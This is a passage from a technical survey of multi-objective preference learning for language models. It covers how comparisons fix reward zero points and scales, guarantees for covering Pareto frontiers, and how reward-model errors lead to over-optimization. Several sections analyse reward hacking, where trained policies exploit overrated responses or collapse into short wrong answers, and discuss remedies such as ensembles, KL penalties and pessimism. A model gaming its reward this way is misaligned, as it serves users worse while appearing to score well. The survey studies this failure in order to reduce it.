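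The work required for each of the T steps depends on the setting. In ExploreUCB, each round takes one noisy measurement and adds an action to the set. In the coverage theorem, T is the number of scalarized problems solved. If each solution is a separate language model, each of the T points requires a full training run and enough scoring to estimate the model's value on each objective. Bayesian optimization over training settings also requires a trained model for each measurement, so the 70 or 160 measurements in the benchmark tests would mean training 70 or 160 models.

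Jiang and colleagues trained six policies per method in their language-model experiment. Halving the theorem's upper bound from its value at six policies would take 48 policies with two objectives and 384 with five. Even at the lower bound's rate, halving would take 12 and 96 policies, respectively.

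## What comparisons reveal about rewards, and which guarantees survive

Human judges only pick the better of two responses. Their choices do not determine the zero point or scale of each reward, unlike the numerical measurements used in the bandit guarantees. Theorems about comparisons therefore need extra assumptions, and most guarantee only one compromise between the objectives rather than the whole frontier.

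### An arbitrary zero for every prompt

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero of a Bradley-Terry reward can differ between prompts as well as between objectives.

Adding a constant to one reward doesn't affect which policy a weighted sum selects, but it can change which policy hypervolume scalarization selects. Suppose the full answer A scores (1, 0), the refusal C scores (0, 1), the reference point is fixed at (0, 0), and a policy answers A with probability p and C otherwise. In the balanced direction, the best policy has equal average rewards, so p = 1 − p and the averages are (0.5, 0.5). If the developer adds 0.5 to every harmlessness score, the condition becomes p = 1.5 − p, so p = 0.75. The policy now averages (0.75, 0.25) in the original units, even though the judges' preferences are the same.

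Only the average shift over prompts matters when a developer scores average rewards. But if the developer scores each response separately, the shift on every prompt matters, so the rule can favour helpfulness on one prompt and harmlessness on the next with no basis in the data.

Measuring each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value removes the problem for averages. Adding 0.5 to harmlessness also raises its best value from 1 to 1.5, so the shortfalls are still 1 − p and p, and the balanced policy is still the coin flip. However, the developer must first estimate the best value of every objective.

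### A scale that depends on the judges

*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives each objective its own noise level s. A judge comparing two options prefers the first with probability σ((f_1 − f_2) / s), where f_1 and f_2 are the options' values on that objective. This probability depends only on the ratio of the difference to the noise, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a small difference with consistent judges from a large difference with inconsistent ones.

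Suppose two responses differ by 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Judges of helpfulness, with a noise level of 1, pick the better response 73% of the time, while judges of harmlessness, with a noise level of 1/3, do so 95% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then gives a reward difference of 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. Clearer instructions to annotators could therefore give an objective more influence, even if nobody thinks it is more important.

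Tripling harmlessness turns equal weights into weights of 0.25 and 0.75, because 0.5 r_1 + 0.5 × 3r_2 = 2 × (0.25 r_1 + 0.75 r_2). The factor of 2 has the same effect as halving β. The other rules also respond to scale, but not always in the same direction. With equal weights and only A and C available, the share of full answers is:

| Rule | Original rewards | Harmlessness plus 0.5 | Harmlessness times 3 |
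|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Hypervolume, reference point at (0, 0) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Chebyshev, shortfall from the best values | 50% | 50% | 25% |

When the harmlessness scores are tripled, hypervolume scalarization moves towards helpfulness because fewer refusals are needed to reach the required balance. The shortfall version instead moves towards harmlessness because each missing refusal counts three times as much.

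Shifting a reward, or multiplying it by the same positive number everywhere, doesn't change which policies dominate others on average reward. At most, it changes which frontier policy a given weight vector selects. But if judges are more consistent on some prompts than on others, those prompts count for more in the averages, and the frontier can change.

### Steering average rewards into a target set

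Xiong and Singh prove guarantees for a developer who has separate comparisons for each objective. They assume that each reward lies between 0 and B and is a weighted sum of h known features of the prompt and response, so learning a reward means estimating h weights. To fix each reward's zero point, they also assume that a known base policy has the same known average reward, C, on every objective.

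The choice of base policy affects which mixture counts as balanced. Suppose the base policy gives the full answer 25% of the time and refuses otherwise, so in the original units it averages 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness. Setting both averages to C raises helpfulness by 0.5 relative to harmlessness, which makes the base policy the balanced mixture. Balance now means equal gains over the base policy, which may be a sensible convention, but comparisons can't show whether it is the right one.

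The target set of acceptable average rewards contains every non-negative vector z with

(α_1 z_1^p + … + α_M z_M^p)^(1/p) ≥ c.

Here the α_i are importance weights, c is a threshold, and p ≤ 1 controls how far a high reward on one objective can make up for a low one on another. Setting p = 1 gives a weighted sum, and letting p fall towards −∞ gives the smallest entry. The loss is the distance from the policy's average penalized rewards to this set. Each step of the offline algorithm, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, has four parts:

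1. Fit the rewards to the comparisons, favouring estimates under which the current weighted sum cannot reach a high value. This pessimism guards against chasing overestimated rewards.
2. Find the policy that maximizes the current weighted sum.
3. Average its estimated reward vector with those from earlier steps.
4. Find the point of the target set nearest to this average, and use the direction towards it as the next weights.

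For example, suppose the target is at least 0.5 on both objectives, with no KL penalty. If the first policy always answers A, its average is (1, 0) and the nearest acceptable point is (1, 0.5). The direction from the average to that point is straight towards harmlessness, so the next policy always answers C. The average of the two policies is (0.5, 0.5), which meets the target. The algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies from all its steps, which here is the coin flip between A and C.

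With N comparisons per objective and T steps, the output's distance to the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most an amount of order

K · M^1.5 · √(h/N) + B · √(M/T),

ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from estimating the rewards and the second from stopping after T steps. More steps require more computing but no more human judgements.

The factor K depends on how well the comparisons cover the features. If the compared responses hardly ever differ along some combination of features, the judgments give almost no information about its value, and K becomes large. If they never differ along it, the bound grows as comparisons are added. K also grows exponentially with the maximum possible size of the reward parameters, because it is hard to infer the size of a large reward difference from judges' choices. Judges choose the higher-reward response 99.3% of the time when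 the reward gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons.

In the online version, the current policy generates new pairs of responses. Each group of users names the objective on which a pair differs most and gives its preference on that objective. The algorithm estimates the importance weights from how often users name each objective, using a model that multiplies each weight by the reward difference. The estimated weights therefore depend on the scales of the rewards. The excess distance falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and each round now needs new judgements.

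This result assumes that, on every objective, the best policy's responses differ from the reference policy's by some minimum amount on average. Its constant also contains a polynomial in exp(1/β). Since exp(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05, the theorem establishes a rate but doesn't give a usable number of comparisons.

Groups can have different target sets. Aiming for their overlap keeps the 1/√T rate. The alternative is to minimize a combined measure of the groups' distances to their target sets, whose exponent q gives the worst-served groups more weight as it increases. The rate is then T^(−1/(2q)), so at q = 2, halving that term takes 16 times as many steps.

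Xiong and Singh also tested a practical version on Llama-2-7B with ready-made reward models. For harmlessness and helpfulness at equal weights and p = 0.5, its distance to the target was 0.015, compared with 0.078 for averaging the parameters of separately trained models, 0.103 for combining their response probabilities with fixed weights, and 1.314 for training directly on the non-linear score. The last method had to replace negative rewards with zero, and Xiong and Singh suspect that this left training without a useful gradient. How many responses this affects depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale.

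The arbitrary zero also affects one of their comparisons with *max-min* training, which maximizes the lowest reward. On harmlessness and humour, their method scored (1.097, 1.297) and max-min training scored (1.530, 1.146), so max-min had the higher minimum. Adding 0.1 to every harmlessness score would reverse the ranking, because their method's minimum would rise to 1.197 while max-min's would stay at 1.146.

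### A guarantee for one constrained policy

Li and colleagues maximize a fixed weighted sum of some objectives while requiring a minimum average on others. Their *primal-dual* method gives each requirement a multiplier, which rises when the policy falls below the minimum and declines when the policy exceeds it. The policy and multiplier can overshoot in turn, so ordinary versions of the method may oscillate without settling.

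Their small example has two responses. One scores 1 on helpfulness and −0.7 on safety, and the other scores 0 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Average safety must be at least 0, so the policy can give the first response at most 30% of the time. Ordinary updates don't converge even on this problem. The optimistic version takes a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier, then uses the trial values to correct the real step.

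For an unrestricted policy, Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Their guarantee covers the last policy, which a developer would normally deploy, whereas Xiong and Singh's covers a mixture of all the policies from their run. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and at least one policy that meets every requirement by some margin. For neural networks, the method only gets within some distance of the best policy, and that distance depends on the errors in the updates.

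The proof applies to the learned rewards and doesn't bound their distance from the true ones. The effect of a minimum standard also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the developer adds 0.2 to both safety scores in the example, the permitted share of helpful responses rises from 30% to 50%. The method still converges, but to a policy that violates the original requirement. Safety labels on individual responses can give the zero a meaning, which comparisons cannot do. The dataset in Li and colleagues' experiment includes both safety annotations and preferences.

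In that experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the optimistic method scored higher than the ordinary one on both helpfulness and safety. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment tests robustness rather than performance in typical training.

### Exploring once for every preference

Qiu and colleagues come closer to covering a frontier, but with more informative feedback. Their learner acts for H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, and knows neither the rewards nor the effects of its actions. After each action, it observes a noisy score between 0 and 1 for every objective, and these scores are correct on average. The aim is to minimize the largest weighted shortfall,

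max over i of w_i (V_i* + ι − V_i),

where V_i is the policy's average total reward on objective i, V_i* is the best achievable value and ι is a small positive constant.

For one preference vector w, the algorithm trains a separate policy for each objective to estimate V_i*. It increases the training weight on objectives with large weighted shortfalls and updates the main policy on the resulting weighted sum. It uses optimistic estimates so that it tries actions it has little data on. Getting within ε of the best possible value takes about H⁴S²A/ε² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, and every round includes separate exploration for each objective.

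A developer who wants policies for many preferences would have to repeat all of this for each one, so the paper's second method separates exploration from planning. During exploration, the learner gets a bonus for visiting states and actions whose rewards or effects are still uncertain, even if they seem to have low value. It then uses the same data to compute a policy for any preference vector, with no further interaction. Exploration takes about H⁶S²A/ε² rounds, so with M objectives this method saves data once the developer wants more than roughly H²/M policies, which is 50 for ten steps and two objectives.

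This implies a form of coverage. For any Pareto-optimal policy, weights inversely proportional to its shortfalls make its weighted shortfalls equal. A policy within ε of the best value for those weights is then worse than the Pareto-optimal policy by at most ε/w_i on objective i. With two equally weighted objectives, the loss is at most 2ε on each. The guarantee weakens near the ends of the frontier, where one weight is close to zero.

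The developer can therefore aim at any part of the frontier and know roughly how close the result will be. How many preferences are needed to represent the whole frontier is a separate question. The proof covers only finite environments with numerical scores. Extending it to comparisons would require a convention for the rewards' scale but not for their zero point, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the shortfall.

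### Learning the weights is not learning the rewards

Cherukuri and Lala (2025) appear to offer the missing result in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*. They state that about M/ε² noisy comparisons are enough to recover an ε-approximation of a frontier with M objectives. Their judges compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and give one overall preference. A judge with weights w prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability σ(w · (R_i − R_j)), where R_i and R_j are the trajectories' reward vectors.

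The proof estimates only w. It fits a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences R_i − R_j between vector-valued rewards, so these differences must already be known, even though the abstract describes the rewards as latent. The detailed algorithm also takes the reward function as an input.

Overall comparisons could not reveal both rewards anyway. With equal weights, A and C each have an overall score of 0.5, and the half-answer B, at (0.4, 0.4), has 0.4. None of the three dominates another. If A and C were both at (0.5, 0.5), the overall scores and comparisons would be the same, but A and C would both dominate B, so the frontier would be different.

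The stated rate doesn't follow from the written proof either. The proof uses about M/ε′² comparisons to estimate the regression loss within ε′, but a loss error of ε′ can leave an error of order √ε′ in the weights. To estimate the weights within ε, ε′ must therefore be of order ε², which requires about M/ε⁴ comparisons. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 times as many as the stated rate gives. A sharper analysis could probably restore the stated rate for the weights, since Xiong and Singh use a logistic-regression bound whose error falls as 1/√N.

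The definition of success is also weak when judges agree. It requires the recovered solutions to match the frontier's weighted value for every weight vector in the estimated range. If all judges weigh the objectives equally, that range contains only the equal-weight vector. Every mixture of A and C then has a weighted value of 0.5, so a set containing only A would count as recovering all of them.

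The paper separately shows that about 1/ε^(M−1) random weight vectors, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to cover the range of weights if an exact solver finds the best policy for each. This coverage argument applies to known rewards.

### Finding the frontier of a fixed list

Comparisons can identify a whole frontier if the candidates already exist. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, study K language models that judges compare on one objective at a time. Their *strict* frontier leaves out a model only if another is better on every objective. This frontier depends only on how the models rank within each objective, so identifying it doesn't require a zero point or scale for the rewards.

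For each model and objective, the algorithm estimates a *Borda score*, the model's average probability of beating the other models on that objective. These scores rank the models in the same order as the hidden Bradley-Terry rewards, and a developer can estimate a model's score by comparing it with random opponents. In each phase, the algorithm collects more comparisons for the models it hasn't yet classified, then accepts or rejects those whose status has become clear.

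The algorithm returns exactly the right frontier with probability at least 1 − δ. If every model's classification gap is at least Δ, this takes about MK/Δ² comparisons, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic and constant factors. But the constants are large. For ten models, two objectives, 95% confidence, gaps of at least 0.5 and rewards that differ by at most 1, the lower bound is 171 comparisons, while the algorithm's guaranteed upper bound is about 3 million.

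The procedure needs far fewer comparisons than its guarantee allows when some models are easy to classify. On three sets of logged human comparisons, it found the frontier implied by the full logs in every trial, using 4 to 17 times fewer comparisons than the same procedure without early elimination. In the largest set, three of 35 models were on the frontier for five objectives.

Rankings alone can't determine the Pareto frontier once policies can mix responses. Suppose judges rank A above B above C on helpfulness and the reverse on harmlessness, and a coin flip between A and C averages (0.5, 0.5) on the two rewards. The coin flip dominates B if B is at (0.4, 0.4) but not if B is at (0.6, 0.6), and the rankings are the same in both cases. Deciding whether B is on the frontier of policies therefore requires information about the size of the reward differences.

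Astudillo and colleagues choose which options to compare by drawing random Chebyshev weights and plausible values for each objective. For a finite set of designs, they prove that the algorithm's estimated probability that a design is Pareto optimal converges to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't, but they give no convergence rate. Because Chebyshev scalarization is non-linear, the proof requires the algorithm to occasionally compare designs with one fixed reference design. This design probably provides the common zero that ordinary comparisons lack.

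### What a complete guarantee would need

None of these theorems bounds how well a set of newly trained policies covers the whole true frontier when the rewards come from comparisons:

| Result | Feedback | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Singh | Comparisons on each objective | Regret for one target set |
| Li and colleagues | Learned rewards, taken as given | Convergence to one constrained policy |
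| Qiu and colleagues | Noisy scores | Regret for any chosen preference |
| Cherukuri and Lala | Overall comparisons with known reward vectors | Accuracy of the judges' weights |
| Shan and colleagues | Comparisons on each objective | Exact strict frontier of a fixed list |
| Astudillo and colleagues | Comparisons on each objective | Eventual frontier of a fixed list, with no rate |

Some of the missing pieces exist in separate work. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) gives a method that approximates a whole frontier within any chosen tolerance in finitely many steps, if a solver can handle each subproblem. The worst-case number of steps grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A developer could run such a method on learned rewards and then account for the rewards' errors.

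Suppose the learned rewards have uniformly bounded errors, so that after fixing the zero and scale, every policy's average learned reward is within e of its average true reward on every objective. Suppose also that the trained set covers the learned frontier within ε. Then for any policy on the true frontier, the set contains one whose learned rewards are at most ε lower on each objective. Converting back to true rewards can add an error of up to e for each of the two policies, so the true shortfall is at most ε + 2e. With ε = 0.1 and e = 0.05, it is at most 0.2.

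Training more policies reduces ε. Under Xiong and Singh's assumptions, e falls roughly as √(h/N) if the comparisons cover every combination of features. But the bound on e must hold for every policy training might produce, including those whose responses are very different from the ones annotators compared.

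## What training does with errors in the learned rewards

A reward model can be accurate on most responses and still mislead training, because training moves the policy towards the responses that the reward model scores too highly. With several objectives, one error can badly degrade the policies trained with some weightings of the objectives and barely affect those trained with others.

### Random and systematic error

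Part of the error in a learned reward is random. Another sample of annotators' choices would give a slightly different fit, and these differences shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The rest is systematic. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, right or wrong, more comparisons from the same annotators will not remove that bias from the learned reward.

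A training run uses one fitted reward model, so even a random error stays fixed during the run and training can exploit it. Suppose a developer scores K candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The winner probably owes part of its score to a favourable error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the winner's learned reward then exceeds its true reward by at most σ√(2 log K). With σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.30 for 100 candidates and 0.43 for 10,000.

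When the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the error makes optimization less productive but not harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out this case. If the two have equal variances, half of every gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. For the true reward to fall while the learned reward rises, the error must have a different distribution, such as one with heavier tails, or depend systematically on the response.

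### A bound for errors of known size

Suppose that for every prompt and response, the learned reward for objective m is within ε_m of the true one. For any policy, the learned and true weighted values then differ by at most

ε_w = w_1 ε_1 + … + w_M ε_M.

Write V for the true weighted value minus the KL penalty and V̂ for the learned version. Let π* maximize V and let π̂, the trained policy, maximize V̂. Then

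V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε_w ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε_w ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε_w.

The outer steps each replace one reward with the other, which changes the value by at most ε_w. The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the learned rewards. The trained policy therefore loses at most 2ε_w in true value. With errors of up to 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the loss is at most 0.25 at equal weights and 0.1 with all the weight on helpfulness.

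The weak point is again that the limit on the errors must hold even for responses unlike any that annotators compared. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits the loss into how far the learned reward underrates the best policy's responses and how far it overrates the trained policy's responses. The second part is hard to control because the reward errors and the trained policy depend on the same comparisons. As a result, strong optimization pushes the policy toward responses for which the reward model had little training data and superficial signs of quality dominate the score, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026).

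### Losing the middle of the frontier

Add a response D to the full answer A at (1, 0), the half-answer B at (0.4, 0.4) and the refusal C at (0, 1). D sounds both helpful and careful but is neither. Its true rewards are (0.1, 0.1) and its learned rewards are (0.8, 0.8), while the other three responses have correct scores. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policies under the learned rewards are:

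| Weight on helpfulness | Share of D | Average learned rewards | Average true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.14, 0.14) |
| 0.7 | 72% | (0.84, 0.58) | (0.34, 0.08) |
| 0.8 | 49% | (0.89, 0.40) | (0.55, 0.05) |
| 0.9 | 27% | (0.94, 0.22) | (0.76, 0.03) |
| 1.0 | 12% | (0.97, 0.10) | (0.89, 0.01) |

A plot of the learned rewards would show an excellent frontier with a strong balanced policy. Under the true rewards, that policy is far worse than the (0.48, 0.48) that equal weights gave without D. Training still finds the end of the frontier because A's correct helpfulness score of 1 is higher than D's inflated 0.8. The bound is too loose to help here. With errors of 0.7 on both objectives, it allows a loss of 1.4, which is more than the whole range of the rewards. The actual loss at equal weights is 0.40, including the penalty.

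The reverse happens when one reward model greatly overrates a response that the other correctly scores very low. In this example, a response E replaces D. E is confident, dangerous nonsense, with learned rewards of (1.4, −0.8) and true rewards of (0.1, −0.8). With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy gives E 98% of the time and true helpfulness falls to 0.12. At equal weights, the policy gives E only 5% of the time because of its low harmlessness score, and the true averages are still (0.46, 0.42). An error on one objective affects the combined reward in proportion to that objective's weight, so it does the most damage near that objective's end of the frontier, unless better responses outscore the overrated one there.

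Some errors only move a policy along the frontier. In the original three-response example, suppose the reward model gives the refusal a harmlessness of 1.1 instead of 1. At equal weights, the true averages shift from (0.48, 0.48) to (0.38, 0.60). A developer with correct rewards would get almost the same result by putting a weight of 0.475 on helpfulness. The frontier can still be reached, but users who ask for balance get more caution than they asked for. Errors in a reward's scale also move the policy along the frontier. Changing the weights between 0.2 and 0.8 does not correct the error on D, because D has the highest learned score throughout that range.

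Sampling more weights therefore cannot correct the error. With 11 evenly spaced weights, D is the most likely response for five of the policies, and with 101 it is the most likely response for 59. All the runs use the same reward models, so the new policies repeat the same mistake, and a method that spaces policies evenly by learned reward would spread them across a part of the frontier that doesn't exist. Fitting separate reward models for each run would vary the random errors, but it would take far more resources, and a systematic error would still appear in all of them.

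### Rare responses and short training runs

D can cause trouble even when it is rare. Suppose the reference policy gives D 1% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other three responses. The average error in each reward over the reference policy's responses is then only 0.007, but at equal weights the optimal policy still gives D 20% of the time at β = 0.1 and 85% of the time at β = 0.05.

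These figures describe the end point of training, and a short run may stop well before it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect the policy over a fixed length of training. However, the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. The proof covers a simple policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

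The same paper shows that an error can even help. If the policy already gives a mediocre response often, training can make that response more likely and stall progress towards a better one, so underrating it speeds up training. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When the reward was half a point per constraint, which is an equally weighted sum, the model sometimes learned only the easier constraint, but it could learn both when the reward was for satisfying both. With several objectives, which responses count as mediocre depends on the weights. Underrating the half-answer B may speed up training towards A, but it harms a developer who wants help and caution in the same response.

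Since some ranking mistakes matter far more than others, accuracy on a test set only weakly predicts how a reward model will behave in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and devised a version of ranking accuracy that excludes mistakes unlikely to do harm. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

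### Over-optimization

*Over-optimization* occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgements, which would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by this large model, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

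The true reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

d(a − b·d) for picking the best of n responses, and
d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The labels contained no noise, because the large model always marked the response it scored higher. Inconsistent annotators therefore cannot explain the fall.

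Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the true reward.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that with N comparisons and a KL budget of K, which limits how far the policy can drift, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log N, K). The budget should therefore grow only with log N. In the paper's experiments, the best true reward followed √log N closely as N rose from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log N by only 40%. The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest reward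 model, log N fitted about as well as √log N.

The theory and the experiments cover a single reward. If the same reasoning applies to several rewards, objectives with different amounts of data need different budgets, and a policy that relies mostly on a poorly measured objective should stay closer to the reference policy than one that relies mostly on a well-measured objective. Using the same β for all weightings of the objectives does not account for this.

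*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a learned one. An error in the weighted reward multiplies the odds of a response by exp(error/β). D's error of 0.7 multiplies its odds by about 1,100 at β = 0.1, but by only 33 at β = 0.2. The paper describes the loss of true reward as growing exponentially, but this can hold only up to a point because the loss cannot exceed the range of the true reward. The formula also assumes exact optimization. On summarization and safety tasks, three common training methods fell well short of the highest reward possible at the same divergence, so real runs may exploit errors less efficiently than in these examples.

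### Stronger KL penalties

Raising β is the simplest remedy, and it has a clear cost when the aim is to cover a frontier. With D in the example and equal reference probabilities, the results are:

| β | Share of D at equal weights | True reward on each objective at equal weights | True helpfulness with all weight on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
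| 1 | 32% | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The penalty improves the middle of the frontier but moves the ends inwards, so the frontier becomes shorter. The reference policy averages 0.375 on each objective, so at equal weights any amount of training on these rewards does worse than no training, though training is still worthwhile at the ends.

Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

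A penalty can also fail when a few errors are very large. Suppose the learned reward overrates one response by 1,000 points, and the policy raises its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average learned reward rises by about 1 and the divergence by only 0.006, while the true reward hardly changes. *Reward shaping* limits such errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned reward with the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats a reference response, which lies between 0 and 1. With several objectives, this also changes the trade-offs, because a further point of reward counts for less once a response is well ahead of the reference.

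Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, recommends a stronger penalty when the reward may be wrong. Where feasible, Gans prefers to keep a general model and choose among its responses once the weights are known. That gives users flexibility but doesn't correct the reward errors, so choosing the response with the highest learned score at equal weights still yields D.

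### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that differ in their training data or starting parameters. Developers can average their scores, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats these three rules as limits of a single pessimistic formula. One way to write it is

−(1/η) · log(average of exp(−η r)),

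where r runs over the models' scores. A value of η near zero gives the average, a small value gives approximately the average minus η/2 times the variance, and a very large value gives the minimum.

If four of five models give D a score of 0.8 on both objectives and the fifth gives it the correct 0.1, the average is 0.66. At equal weights and β = 0.1, the policy still produces D 68% of the time. With η = 10, D's score falls to 0.26 and its share to 4%. Using the lowest of the five scores brings the share below 1%. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that in reinforcement learning, conservative ensembles always reduced over-optimization and outperformed a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimization without reducing performance.

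But if all five models score D at 0.8, every rule returns 0.8. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result of training on its average approaches the result of training on the average reward the fitting procedure would produce, so any bias in that average remains.

Afrin and Shihab quantify how much averaging reward models helps when their errors are partly correlated. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has an error variance of σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and no number of such models does better than two independent ones. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the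 scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a verifier or new human judgements.

### Pessimistic estimates

*Pessimism* means training on a deliberately low estimate of the reward, such as the lowest score in an ensemble. If the estimate never exceeds the true reward, it cannot overrate the trained policy's responses, and the only remaining loss comes from underrating the best policy's responses. Annotators then need to cover only the responses of good policies, rather than those of every policy that training might produce.

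*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to choosing among N responses by subtracting a penalty that grows as a response becomes less typical. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and trains policies on film-review and summarization tasks without a KL penalty.

Each weight vector has its own best policy, so the comparisons have to cover all of these policies. If annotators saw mostly balanced responses, pessimism will lower the rewards of responses at the ends of the frontier and shorten it, much as a KL penalty does. Unequal uncertainty also moves policies along the frontier. If the developer subtracts 0.1 from the refusal's harmlessness in the three-response example because few annotators saw refusals, the policy at equal weights moves from (0.48, 0.48) to (0.58, 0.38), which makes the model less cautious.

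### Fresh comparisons along the frontier

New judgements of the trained policies' own responses can correct a systematic error, provided the annotators don't share it. In the case where the reference policy gives D 1% of the time, annotators would compare D with a different response in 2% of pairs from the reference policy, but in 32% of pairs from the policy trained at equal weights with β = 0.1.

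The pairs need to come from several points on the frontier. If the reference policy gives E 1% of the time, E makes up 0.2% of responses at equal weights but 62% with all the weight on helpfulness. Comparisons collected only from a balanced policy would almost never include E. After refitting the rewards, the developer has to train again, and the new policies may exploit other errors. The procedure therefore takes several rounds, each requiring judgements on every objective.

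Xiong and Singh's online algorithm works in such rounds. It favours reward estimates under which the weighted sum could reach a high value, so the policy tries responses whose value is uncertain, and the next comparisons test them. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which a seemingly simpler method, picking pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, did no better than picking pairs at random.

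### Tests with several objectives

Few studies test these remedies on more than one learned reward, and none seems to have measured how well ensembles or pessimism preserve coverage of a language model's true frontier. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It studied combinations of reward models and found that correlation between the models affects where over-optimization begins. Its method treats each reward as a constraint and adjusts the reward's weight during training to keep its value within the range where it is still a good measure of quality. This protects a single policy from over-optimization, but the method cannot reach any part of the frontier beyond those ranges.

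*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) addresses a whole set of policies by using pessimistic estimates of their values when maximizing hypervolume. This improved results on standard artificial benchmarks, which don't involve language models or human comparisons.

One quality can fall during training even when its reward is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. The models often collapsed into short wrong answers, even though both rewards measured what they were meant to. Suppose, in their simplified model, that a quick guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, while careful work is short 10% of the time and right 91% of the time. The guess has the higher sum, 1.10 to 1.01. Neither option dominates the other, so training has correctly found the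 end of the frontier that equal weights select. In this model, any weight above 0.53 on correctness would reverse the choice.

Reweighting was less reliable in the real runs. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Li, Woo and colleagues instead gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct. With this change, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% under the plain sum of the rewards. Its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

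## Training a set of language models to span the frontier

The most direct way to build a set of policies is to choose several weight vectors and train a separate model for each with a full reinforcement-learning run. Lee and colleagues note that covering a frontier this way usually takes many more runs than there are objectives.

If one of these runs goes badly, the others are unaffected, although they share any errors in the reward models. Methods that need less compute share more than the reward models, and some spread reward errors in less obvious ways.

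### Objectives that fall during training

Separate runs cover the frontier only if each one gets close to its optimum. Lu and Jiang studied a common problem they call *cross-objective interference*. They define it as one objective falling from its peak by more than the noise in its scores and more than 15% of its range, while another keeps improving.

Five of the nine methods in their comparison work on the rewards: a weighted sum with equal weights, a Lagrangian method that enforces minimum levels, smooth Chebyshev scalarization, dynamic reward weighting, and PAMA, which computes new weights at each step. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, combine the gradients of the objectives.

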